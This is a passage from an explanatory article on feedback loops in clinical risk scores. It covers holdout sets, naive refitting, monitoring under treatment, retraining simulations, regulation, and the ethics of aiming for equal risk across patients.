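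They also let analysts choose how often to update. The lowest growth in total excess cost that their bound allows is N^(2/3), which they reach when both the size of the holdout set and the number of updates per year grow as N^(1/3). Leaving out constants, the excess then has three parts of equal size:

- **People without a score:** N^(1/3) updates, each with N^(1/3) people held out, make N^(2/3).
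- **Sampling error:** the error per person is 1/n, or N^(−1/3), which adds up to N^(2/3) over N people.
- **Drift between updates:** this is proportional to the time between updates, N^(−1/3), and also adds up to N^(2/3).

A population eight times as large therefore has four times the excess cost, or half as much per person.

If analysts never update or update naively, the excess grows at least in proportion to N, so more data does not reduce it per person. The proof for naive updating uses two consecutive periods. If the first score is inaccurate, patients are worse off immediately. If it is accurate, doctors use it to lower the risk, so the outcomes no longer reflect native risk and the refitted score is inaccurate in the second period. This happens even without drift, in which case it is best not to update.

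A hospital with a fixed update schedule cannot achieve the N^(2/3) rate. Drift between updates adds the same cost per patient however large the population is, so the excess cost still grows in proportion to N. But Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, if updates are frequent enough, the holdout strategy comes as close as one likes, in a large population, to one that gets the same kind of data without withholding anyone's score.

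These results assume that no score works better than native risk itself and that harm grows with the score's squared error. The first assumption fails in the running example with k = 2, where a score of 1 lowers the person's risk to 0.23, further than the correct score of 0.6 does. It is more plausible when care is limited, because overestimating one patient's risk then takes care away from another.

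### The pre-eclampsia score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate the danger of naive updating with a deliberately exaggerated case. Suppose women with a certain record have a 60% native risk of pre-eclampsia. Doctors use the score to identify these women and give almost all of them aspirin, and their risk falls to 2%. A naive refit then gives them a score of about 2%. Doctors who trust the new score don't give aspirin, even to women they would have treated on their own judgement, and the risk rises to perhaps 70%, higher than with no score.

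To plan a real update of the ASPRE score, they assumed a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a refit every five years, which gives an N of 400,000. They assumed that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest assessed risk. From published studies, they estimated that 2.35% of women would develop pre-eclampsia if doctors had no score.

One method gave a best holdout size of 12,684, with a 90% confidence interval from 10,811 to 14,556, and another gave 13,313. The paper recommends about 12,000, which its abstract rounds to 10,000. With 12,684 women held out, the risk for the others would be 2.03%, and there would be 8,177 cases in five years.

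The 12,684 women in the holdout set would have about 41 more cases than if they had scores, because their risk would be 2.35% instead of 2.03%. The other 387,000 women would have about 1,240 fewer cases than if nobody had a score. The exact size of the holdout set matters little as long as it is not too small. Holding out 5,000 women too many would add fewer than 20 cases to the total, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a size towards the upper end.

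The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how the score improves with more data. It relies on synthetic data designed to resemble the original ASPRE data, which the researchers did not have access to.

### Is it acceptable to withhold a score?

A holdout set deliberately withholds information about some patients, and one objection is that a doctor should use the best information available for each patient. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout set everyone's score becomes inaccurate, so in many settings it is unethical not to use one. They concede that where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable, hospitals have to accept a less accurate score for everyone.

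Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine the objection in more detail in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Two of the group, Louis Aslett and James Liley, also helped to develop the method. The group points out that the usual justification for a randomised trial, that doctors do not know which treatment is better, does not apply to a holdout set, because doctors would have no reason to use the score unless they believed it helped. The justification has to be that withholding the score from a few people keeps it accurate for the rest.

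Consent matters, but it is difficult to ask for without biasing the score, because patients who volunteer to go without a score differ from those who do not. Random selection avoids this bias only if nobody asks the patients first. Hospitals could instead select whole practices or regions at random. Patients in the same practice would then receive equal care, but care would depend on where people live, and the chosen areas might not represent the country.

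Whether a holdout set is acceptable depends on what the score predicts. Chislett and colleagues think one could be defensible for SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions, because the outcome is usually not imminent and the score is only one of many things a doctor considers. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates the risk of sepsis every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital. A missed warning could kill a patient, and people that ill are in no position to give consent. Yet an inaccurate score also does the most harm in these situations. Chislett and colleagues also warn that holding people out without their consent could damage trust in the health service, and they call for more research on what patients and doctors think.

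### Predicting the risk under each treatment

Holdout sets are necessary only if there is no good alternative. The main candidate is prediction under interventions, which estimates a patient's risk with and without a treatment. If analysts can estimate both risks correctly, it does not matter that an earlier score influenced who received the treatment.

Suppose that 1,000 women have the same record, and that their risk of pre-eclampsia is 20% without aspirin and 5% with it. Because of a score, doctors give aspirin to 800 of them. Forty of the treated women and 40 of the untreated women develop pre-eclampsia, so a naive refit gives a risk of 8%. An analyst who knows who took aspirin can find the correct 20% by looking at the 200 untreated women, but only if they are otherwise like the treated ones. If doctors didn't give those 200 women aspirin because they noticed something reassuring that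 is not in the record, the women's risk might be only 10%. To correct for this, the analyst needs to know what the doctors noticed.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, describe how common ways of handling treatment go wrong. One is to include the treatment as a covariate. A New Zealand model called PREDICT gives a 75-year-old smoker who takes blood pressure medicine a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If one changes the entry for the medicine to "no", the risk falls to 11%. Stopping the medicine would not have this effect. People who take it often have a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out.

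Another approach is to fit the model only to people who received the treatment. In a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, all included only patients who had received it, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should. Doctors had already judged those patients suitable, so the predictions may not hold for patients still waiting for a decision.

Developers can also ignore treatment, in which case the score estimates risk under current care. Researchers built a model to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

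This last criticism also applies to holdout sets. Held-out pneumonia patients with asthma would still receive intensive care, so their native risk would be low too. Native risk is therefore a good guide for deciding who needs help beyond usual care, but it can mislead doctors who withdraw usual care because a score is low.

Prediction under interventions avoids this, but it needs far more data. According to van Geloven and colleagues, analysts need to know when each patient started and stopped treatment, and everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, including influences that changed over time. They also have to start follow-up at the moment of the treatment decision. Even then, they must argue that they have missed no important influence. Randomised trials make this easier, but they are often small, exclude many kinds of patients and lose information when people stop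 taking the treatment.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that many hospitals can meet these requirements. A doctor who sees a high score may arrange more frequent visits or order tests sooner, and records rarely show that the score was the reason. If doctors always treat a certain kind of patient, the data contain no untreated patients of that kind. Hospitals could randomise the treatment itself, but this would interfere with care more than withholding a score does. Causal modelling therefore looks most promising for a single, well-recorded treatment such as a statin, and least promising for a score like SPARRA, to which each doctor responds differently.

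### Why records and outcomes are not enough

Without a record of treatment, analysts cannot separate native risk from the doctors' response. Suppose that people with the record in the running example had a score of 0.6, and that their true risk turned out to be 0.40. At least three explanations fit:

| Native risk this year | Strength of response (k) | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
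| 0.60 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 4.45 | 0.40 |

The correct new score is 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80, depending on which explanation is true. Data from more patients would make the figure of 0.40 more precise but would not show which explanation is true. The old score of 0.6 would show this if native risk had not changed since, but then there would be little reason to update.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if analysts know exactly how the score's average benefit depends on its average accuracy. This gives them only one equation, but native risk is a function with a value for every record, and many functions satisfy the equation. A holdout set solves the problem because analysts know that nobody in it responded to a score.

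### Monitoring when treatment hides outcomes

Before updating a score, a hospital needs to know whether the score has become inaccurate. Treatment makes this hard to tell. If a patient with a predicted risk of 80% receives antibiotics and stays well, the prediction may have been right or wrong.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, study models that predict a patient's risk without additional treatment. The simplest check is to use only patients who did not receive any. These are mostly patients with low predictions, so an overall error rate for them says little about everyone else, and it can change merely because doctors start to treat different people. Feng and colleagues instead compare predictions with outcomes separately at each level of predicted risk. They prove that this comparison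 can validly detect a change under either of two conditions:

- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. If doctors also consider other facts, analysts can compare patients who share those facts as well.
- **Constant selection bias:** doctors may use information that is not in the record, so untreated patients may be healthier than others with the same prediction, but the difference in risk stays the same over time. The measured risk is then wrong by a fixed amount, and analysts can still see it change.

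Their procedure adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions, patient by patient. It raises an alarm if the total since any earlier date is larger than chance would explain. In simulations, it took longer to detect a problem when doctors trusted the model more. The model had become least accurate for patients with the highest predictions, and trusting doctors treated nearly all of those patients. If doctors treat 95% of the patients at some level of predicted risk, it takes 20 times as long to observe the same number of untreated patients' outcomes as if they treated none. A rival method, which gives more weight to the kinds of patients who rarely go untreated, detected nothing at the highest level of trust, although Feng and colleagues gave it the true treatment probabilities.

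They also applied the procedure to past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020. The cause could have been a new policy on anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic or the effects of COVID-19 itself. This shows that the procedure can run on real data, but they had to assume conditional exchangeability, and the model was weak. Continual retraining raised its AUC only from 0.54 to 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

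An alarm alerts a hospital that the score needs attention but does not provide a new score. Refitting on untreated patients relies on the stricter first condition, because a constant bias would carry over into the new score. Refitting this way would also estimate the risk without treatment instead of native risk.

### The Scottish admission score

SPARRA shows what a health service can do when nobody has planned a safe update in advance. Scotland has used the score since 2006. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month, and family doctors can look up their own patients' scores. Version 3 dates from 2012, and its coefficients stayed fixed for about a decade while the monthly scores changed with patients' records.

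Liley and colleagues fitted version 4 to records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see version 3. Version 4 was better at finding patients at risk. Among the 50,000 people it ranked highest, about 4,000 more had an emergency admission or died within the year than among the 50,000 ranked highest by version 3. But replacing version 3 with version 4 would have been a naive update.

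Their proposal to give doctors the higher of the two scores works well for the women in the pre-eclampsia case, whose score would stay at 60% instead of falling to 2%. In a supplement to the holdout paper, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain why the rule does not generalise. Overestimates lead to unnecessary treatment and divert care from others. If analysts keep taking the maximum of all versions, a score can never fall, even when native risk falls. If they drop the oldest version instead, the underestimate returns. In the running example with k = 2, the first score is 0.60, and the next two refits both give 0.40 because doctors are still acting on 0.60. Once the first score is dropped, the maximum falls to 0.40 and true risk rises to 0.50.

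The rule can also underestimate a risk that has grown. The table shows true risk in the running example with k = 2, after native risk has changed permanently from 0.6 and each scheme has settled.

| Scheme | Native risk stays at 0.6 | Rises to 0.8 | Falls to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Naive updating | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Maximum of all versions | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
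| Holdout set, people with a score | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

When native risk rises to 0.8, the maximum is only 0.64, because every refit includes the effect of treatment. When native risk falls to 0.2, the maximum stays at 0.6, and doctors keep treating a patient who is already at the target. With a holdout set, the score is correct in all three cases, but the people held out stay at their native risk.

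### What regulators require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The wording does not fit risk scores perfectly. In the pre-eclampsia case, the loop starts with a correct score rather than a biased one. It is also unclear whether a score that analysts refit every five years "continues to learn".

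The article's requirements do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the standalone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). They apply from August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products. Under the Act, a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that its developer planned and documented at the first assessment.

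The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI, called a predetermined change control plan. Its non-binding guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan to refit a score on all recent patients could pass its own accuracy tests even if the score no longer estimated native risk, because a naively refitted score predicts the outcomes of treated patients well. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by including a holdout set in the plan. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues urge developers to decide, before anyone uses a score, how they will update it.

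Regulation in the United Kingdom can make scores harder to update. A score that prescribes a specific treatment counts as a medical device, so developers often release scores for information only, according to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues. Each doctor then decides how to respond, so analysts have no fixed response to record or model.

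## Has the loop been observed in practice?

In the loop, acting on a score changes people's risk, and refitting the score on the resulting outcomes changes the score. Researchers have measured the first step in hospitals and schools. Evidence for the second comes almost entirely from simulations that alter some outcomes in real patient records to mimic the effect of doctors acting on a score.

One reason is that hospitals rarely update their scores. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, covers 56 models in clinical use, only seven of which had ever been updated. The developers of only one of those seven reported how long the first version had lasted, which was two years. Even SPARRA went about a decade without a refit.

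### Retraining on altered hospital records

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. In their main experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten equal periods, fitted a model to one period to predict death after admission, and simulated its use in the next. They relabelled a fixed share of the flagged patients who died as survivors, to represent deaths that doctors prevented because of the model. This share, the effective intervention rate, ranged from 5% to 75%. They then refitted the model to the altered records, reset its cut-off so that it flagged 90% of deaths, and repeated the process.

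They measured the damage mainly by specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. At an effective rate of 5%, specificity was 0.27 after one retraining, compared with 0.44 for a model fitted to unaltered records, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds. The version published in 2023 gives a loss of 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a news summary for physicians.

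Even a weak effect lowered specificity a surprising amount. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 with no effect, 0.48 at an effective rate of 5%, and 0.41 at 50%, so it fell more between 0% and 5% than between 5% and 50%.

Much of this probably comes from another assumption, that doctors neglect some patients because of a reassuring prediction. To represent this, Vaid and colleagues changed 1% of the survivors whom the model had not flagged into deaths. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die and that the model flags 90 of them. An effective rate of 5% prevents 4.5 of those deaths. With a specificity of 0.60, the model leaves 540 survivors unflagged, so neglect adds 5.4 deaths, all among patients who looked healthy. Catching 90% of deaths, including these, requires a much lower cut-off, which causes false alarms. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs the model even without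 neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as expected when analysts refit a score on patients it has helped. For a doctor who compares a score with a target level, this calibration error matters more than the loss of specificity. Leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, or adding that action as a covariate, improved some measures but did not restore specificity.

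Using one score can also distort a later score for a different outcome. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated the use in New York of a model that predicts kidney injury, then fitted a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's data, 404 occurred within 72 hours of a kidney injury, so preventing the injury could have prevented the death. At an effective rate of 50%, they relabeled 185 of these deaths as survivals, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The new model had never been used, so its developers might have had no reason to suspect a loop.

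The third experiment used both models at once. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which made the other model's prediction invalid. When doctors acted on 75% of correct warnings, about 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the death predictions became invalid. Accuracy fell by 25% for the kidney model and 28% for the death model, largely because it was defined to count every invalid prediction as a failure.

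Retraining is not harmful in itself. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on emergency department records from 2018 to 2023. The model's average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Because this was a simulation on past records, the model's predictions could not have changed who was admitted, so retraining could correct for drift without a loop interfering.

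The concern predates these simulations. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that the more effective a model and its interventions are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Balcarcel and colleagues make the same point about intensive care in the *Lancet Digital Health*. In one of their examples, a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure, doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. They explain how the loop could arise but present no new data on how often it does.

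### When wrong predictions cause the outcome

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates predictions that cause deaths, whereas Vaid and colleagues mainly study predictions that prevent them. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch to palliative care, and the patient then dies. The simulation changes the outcome of survivors flagged by the model to death, with a probability that represents doctors' trust in the model.

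The researchers used 31,269 intensive care stays, in which about 10% of patients died. They fitted the first models to records from 1996 and 1997 and updated them every year until 2019. Without the loop, a random forest updated every year did much better than one that was never updated. When doctors fully trusted the model, the one that was never updated did better.

In a further test with logistic regression, the false positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model flags) started at 0.2 and kept rising over 50 updates. The AUC hardly changed because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed this increase.

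The rate rose fastest when analysts refitted the model on only the latest data, and most slowly when they also kept the original records. Refitting on the past year alone is otherwise a good way to follow drift, but this is a drawback. The rate rose considerably more slowly when doctors trusted the model less.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines what makes this problem worse. The researchers assume that every wrong prediction of death comes true, which they describe as the worst case. With an initial false positive rate of 0.2, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much more than logistic regression, because a flexible model can fit the altered outcomes more closely. At a rate of 0.1, the difference between the models was unclear. More frequent updates did little extra harm if analysts kept all the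 old data, but considerable harm if they discarded it. The researchers also tried to find the altered outcomes so they could remove them, but on a set of credit records, none of their methods found them better than chance.

They state that prevented deaths are fundamentally different and need other methods. Their results therefore give no estimate of how quickly a successful medical score decays, but do show how retraining can entrench a harmful one.

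This kind of loop may already have occurred outside medicine. Malik (2020) studied Zillow, a property website that publishes estimated house prices, and found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate.

### Alerts on hospital wards in Toronto

All these simulations depend on an assumed response. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, measured the response first. They studied CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to warn staff when patients on medical wards are likely to deteriorate. For 100 consecutive alerts, they surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Clinicians who agreed with an alert were more likely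 to act.

The effective intervention rate was close to 10%. Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining at this and higher rates. For CHARTwatch, the AUC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the changes added up over time.

With an effective rate of 10%, alerts lower the true risk of patients with a native risk of 30% to 27%. Refitting on their outcomes gives a score of 27%. If the alert threshold is 20%, these patients still trigger an alert the next year and their risk stays at 27%. If the threshold is 28%, they no longer trigger one, their risk returns to 30%, and the score alternates between the two values. With a response this weak, only patients whose native risk is just above the threshold would cycle this way.

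Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the whole loop, but the retraining was simulated. The 10% estimate also relies on judgements about what would have happened without the alert, and a small change in the AUC does not show that the scores themselves remain correct.

Colacci and colleagues suggest that removing affected patients before retraining may help. They removed everyone who had an alert but did not deteriorate. This could improve how the score ranks patients, but it is unsafe for a score that doctors compare with a target. Every remaining patient with an alert deteriorated, so a model refitted on the new data alone would predict a 100% risk for everyone who triggers an alert.

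### How much do real scores change outcomes?

How far a naive refit distorts a score depends on how much acting on the score changes people's risk.

The weakest common design compares outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a score. Verma and colleagues (2024) did this for CHARTwatch. Among general internal medicine patients, deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted relative reduction of 26%. The 95% confidence interval runs from no reduction to 45%, which includes the 10% from the chart review. The COVID-19 pandemic overlapped with only the last months of the first period (November 2016 to June 2020) but with all of the second (November 2020 to June 2022). *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, warns that such comparisons cannot separate a model's effect from other changes over time.

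Other researchers compare patients whose doctors respond differently to the same alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis in five US hospitals, all flagged by a sepsis warning system called TREWS before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%). But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and the patients whose alerts they confirmed promptly may have differed from the others in ways the records do not show.

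The response to TREWS may also change over time, although the theory treats it as fixed. Feng and colleagues note that clinicians' willingness to use the system depended on their earlier experience with it.

Randomised trials give the strongest evidence. In the CONCERN trial, researchers tested a warning system based on nurses' records by randomising groups of patients instead of individuals. According to the 2026 review, preliminary results showed 35.6% lower mortality and 11.2% shorter hospital stays.

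The table applies each estimate to patients with a native risk of 20%, assuming the same relative reduction holds for the outcome the score predicts.

| System | Source of the estimate | Reduction in risk | Score after a naive refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARTwatch | Survey and chart review | About 10% | 18% |
| TREWS | Prompt confirmation of alerts compared with none | 18.7% | 16% |
| CONCERN | Randomised trial | 35.6% | 13% |

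Effects of this size would noticeably bias a refitted score, but they do not show whether repeated refitting would settle. That depends on how true risk changes with the value of the score, and a trial only compares having a score with not having one. Suppose true risk falls in a straight line as the score rises above doctors' target. If the target is 5%, the reduction from CONCERN gives a slope of about −0.5, and naive updating settles at a true risk of about 15%. If the target is 15%, the same reduction gives a slope of about −1.4, and the score never settles. The hospital would have to know its doctors' target to tell these cases apart.

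The effect can also be close to zero. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts each student's chance of graduating on time and gives the prediction to schools. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of data to compare students just above and just below the cut-offs for the system's risk labels. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. The predictions ranked students accurately. If the true effect is near zero, schools could refit the system on recent students without much bias, but the system would not be bringing anyone's risk closer to a target. The comparison might miss an effect if teachers respond to the predicted probability instead of the label, because students on either side of a cut-off have almost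 the same probability.

### Has anyone measured true risk approaching a target?

None of these studies has measured true risk approaching a target level over successive updates. The studies of real deployments estimate the effect of a score, or of responding to one, but do not follow that effect through repeated refits. The retraining simulations include many refits, but the researchers chose how doctors respond and set no target level. The evidence that stacking brings risk to a target comes only from theory and Liley's simulations.

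To test this, a hospital would have to choose the target before introducing the first score, keep every version of the score, and record what doctors did in response. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, propose that systems of this kind record at least the data available at the time, the model version, the prediction, the rule for acting on it, the action taken, the circumstances (including any decision by a person to override the rule), and the later outcome. They point out that such a record alone cannot show what an action achieved, because it does not contain the outcome that would have followed without the action.

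The hospital would therefore need a comparison group in every epoch. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomise whole units or hospitals, but they warn that a trial can take years, by which time the model may need an update. A trial could continue through several updates. Researchers could then use the units without a score as a holdout set to check whether native risk had changed, and use the other units to check whether true risk was moving towards the target.

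If withholding the score is unacceptable, hospitals where a score above a threshold triggers treatment could compare patients just above and just below that threshold. These patients are usually alike, so a difference in their outcomes shows the effect of treatment. Updates complicate this comparison, because earlier patients' outcomes affect later patients' scores. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes also calculating the score that each patient would have received under other versions of the model and threshold, and comparing patients for whom all these scores are similar.

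In one simulation, a clinic adjusted its threshold after every 100 patients so that it referred 30% of them to a prevention programme. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true figure was 24.7. However, the method gives the effect only for patients near the threshold, so it could not show whether patients at much higher risk were approaching the target.

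The number of patients a study needs depends mainly on how strongly doctors respond. In the running example with k = 2, true risk after three rounds is 0.27 under stacking and 0.45 under naive updating. A study needs about 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the effect is as small as the estimate from the Toronto chart review, the study needs about 6,000 people per group to distinguish a risk of 18% from one of 20%. To follow true risk from year to year, it would need that many in every epoch, and for each kind of record it tracked separately.

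## Is bringing everyone to the same risk a good aim?

Stacking can bring true risk to a target level if doctors' responses are well-intentioned and not too strong. This doesn't show that the target is a good one, or that everyone should have the same target. A health service with a fixed budget usually wants as few emergency admissions as possible, which is a different aim from giving every patient the same risk.

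### The planner's problem

Liley and colleagues describe the purpose of a risk score as an optimisation problem. Every change to a patient's covariates has a cost. The planner wants to minimise average risk after doctors have acted, while keeping average cost at or below a limit C. If the way doctors respond to scores is fixed, the planner can choose only the score for each record, and the best score for this purpose may be inaccurate.

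If the planner can also choose how doctors respond to the score, the score becomes unnecessary. Liley and colleagues prove this by encoding a patient's whole record in the digits of a single number, which doctors could decode and act on. The planner would then only have to decide how much care each kind of patient gets.

To minimise admissions, the planner should give the next unit of care to the patient whose risk it lowers most. Suppose a unit of care lowers anyone's log-odds by 1. One unit would lower one patient's risk from 95% to 87% and another's from 50% to 27%, so the planner would choose the second patient, although the first is much further from any reasonable target. Bringing the first patient down to 20% would take 4.3 units. Liley and colleagues concede that a common risk level does not solve the planner's problem in general, because the cost of reaching it could be arbitrarily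 large.

The two aims can lead to the same decisions. If all risks are below 50% and care works equally well for everyone, each unit of care lowers risk most for the patient at the highest risk. A planner who can only add care would then treat the highest-risk patients until their risk fell to that of the next group, which would even out the risks.

### Two patients at 80%

The aims conflict most when some patients do not respond to care. Liley gives the example of two patients with a native risk of 80%. Care can lower the first patient's risk to any level, even 0%, but cannot lower the second patient's risk at all.

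Suppose that each percentage point on the score prompts enough care to lower the first patient's risk by one point. The first patient's stable score is then 40%, which prompts enough care to lower their risk from 80% to 40%. The second patient's is 80%, which prompts twice as much care but has no effect. Swapping the two amounts would use the same total care and leave the first patient's risk at 0% and the second's at 80%, so the expected number of bad outcomes would fall from 1.2 to 0.8. Giving the second patient no care after the swap would achieve the same result with two-thirds of the original total care.

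Accurate risk estimates cannot produce this swap, because they rank the two patients equally before treatment and rank the second one higher afterwards. Stacking would bring the first patient to the target but keep wasting care on the second. To do better, the planner has to know who benefits from care.

### When safe people get worse

Under the well-intentioned assumption, the risk of people below the target rises as doctors turn to other patients. In the running example with k = 2, stacking raises a person's risk from its native level of 0.05 to 0.07 after one score and 0.14 after five. The risk eventually reaches the target of 0.2, four times its native level.

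The argument for allowing this is that care is limited and everyone has an equal claim to it. Some patients may be at low risk only because they get more care than others, and moving some of that care to others could prevent more admissions than it causes. The target determines whether it does. Suppose ten patients have a native risk of 0.6, ninety have a native risk of 0.05, and a unit of care again changes anyone's log-odds by 1.

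| Policy | Risk of the ten | Risk of the ninety | Expected admissions | Change in total care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.60 | 0.05 | 10.5 | None |
| Equal risk, same total care | 0.07 | 0.07 | 6.9 | None |
| Equal risk at a target of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20.0 | 122 units less |
| Extra care for those above 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 6.5 | 18 units more |

With the same total care, bringing everyone to the same risk prevents about a third of the admissions and raises the ninety patients' risk by two percentage points. With a target of 0.2, admissions nearly double. Doctors withdraw 140 units of care from the ninety, but the other ten need only 18 of those units to reach the target. Philosophers call it levelling down when a policy achieves equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) lists levelling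 down among the objections to fairness rules for algorithms.

Even if there are enough resources to meet the target, a patient who ends up in hospital because her check-ups stopped has good reason to object. She was safe, and her doctors made her less safe for someone else's benefit. Many people think doctors have a stronger duty not to do this than to help a new patient.

Yet a planner who cared only about minimizing total admissions could treat people even worse. Suppose ten patients each have a 20% risk, so two admissions are expected. If doctors take nine units of care from one patient and give one unit to each of the others, the first patient is almost certain to be admitted, while the others' risk falls to about 8%. Expected admissions fall to 1.76. Aiming for equal risk rules out this trade.

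### Care that can only lower risk

Doctors could instead add care for people whose risk is above the target and leave everyone else's care unchanged. Liley allows a range of acceptable risks in place of a single target, and this policy corresponds to a range from zero up to the target.

A ceiling also removes the oscillation. With exact scores and no drift, each new score either lowers a patient's true risk or leaves it unchanged, so the risk converges to a value at or below the ceiling. In the running example with k = 14, the risk never settles under a single target, but under a ceiling it falls to 0.01 after the first score and stays there.

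The disadvantage is that doctors never reduce care after an overshoot, so the patient at 0.01 keeps receiving far more than the ceiling requires. Errors in the scores make this worse, because doctors may add care when a score is too high but never remove any when it is too low. The extra care also requires new money, because doctors don't cut low-risk patients' care to fund it. If the money runs out, someone has to decide which patients to leave above the ceiling.

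How a hospital measures its success affects that decision. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) examines a similar choice in cash transfers. The cheapest way to reduce the number of people below a poverty line is to pay those just below it. Minimising the total shortfall instead gives poorer households at least as much support as less poor ones. In data from 34 countries, it cost no more than minimising the poverty rate, for the same cut in that rate. Similarly, a hospital that counted patients above a 20% risk ceiling would have a reason to treat those at 21% and neglect those at 60%. Adding up how far each patient is above the ceiling would weaken that incentive. But both measures leave out what happens to people on the safe side of the line, and the line is arbitrary.

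### Different targets for different groups

Liley accepts that one target for everybody may be unrealistic. The acceptable risk of a medical emergency may be higher for an older person with a long-term illness than for a healthy young person, so each group could have its own target.

The groups must not depend on anything that treatment can change. Suppose the target risk is 30% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers. If a smoker quits and their risk falls from 35% to 25%, they are below the target for smokers but above the one for non-smokers, which now applies to them. Grouping by age avoids this problem because treatment can't change a person's age.

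In Liley's theory, the target follows from how doctors behave, so nobody has to choose it. In practice, it may depend on a clinic's resources. In the simulated prevention programme of Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues, the 30% limit on referrals raised the cut-off from a risk of 10% to about 18%. In another of their simulations, doctors offered a cholesterol drug only if they needed to treat at most three patients for one to benefit, which implied a cut-off of 30.5%. Neither cut-off was based on what risk patients would accept. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that it is sometimes unclear where cut-offs came from, as with those in a widely circulated chart that US courts use for decisions about release before trial.

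Separate targets also weaken the claim that stacking is equitable. In the extreme case, every kind of record could be its own group, with its native risk as the target. Everyone would then start at the target, and nothing would change. Whether the result is fair depends on which differences in risk are accepted as unavoidable when the groups are chosen. Setting a higher target for poor neighbourhoods would mean accepting the effects of poverty as if they were as unavoidable as the effects of age. Liley's simulation avoids this by grouping people only by age and medical history, although a long medical history can result from past poor care.

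### Greatest risk or greatest benefit?

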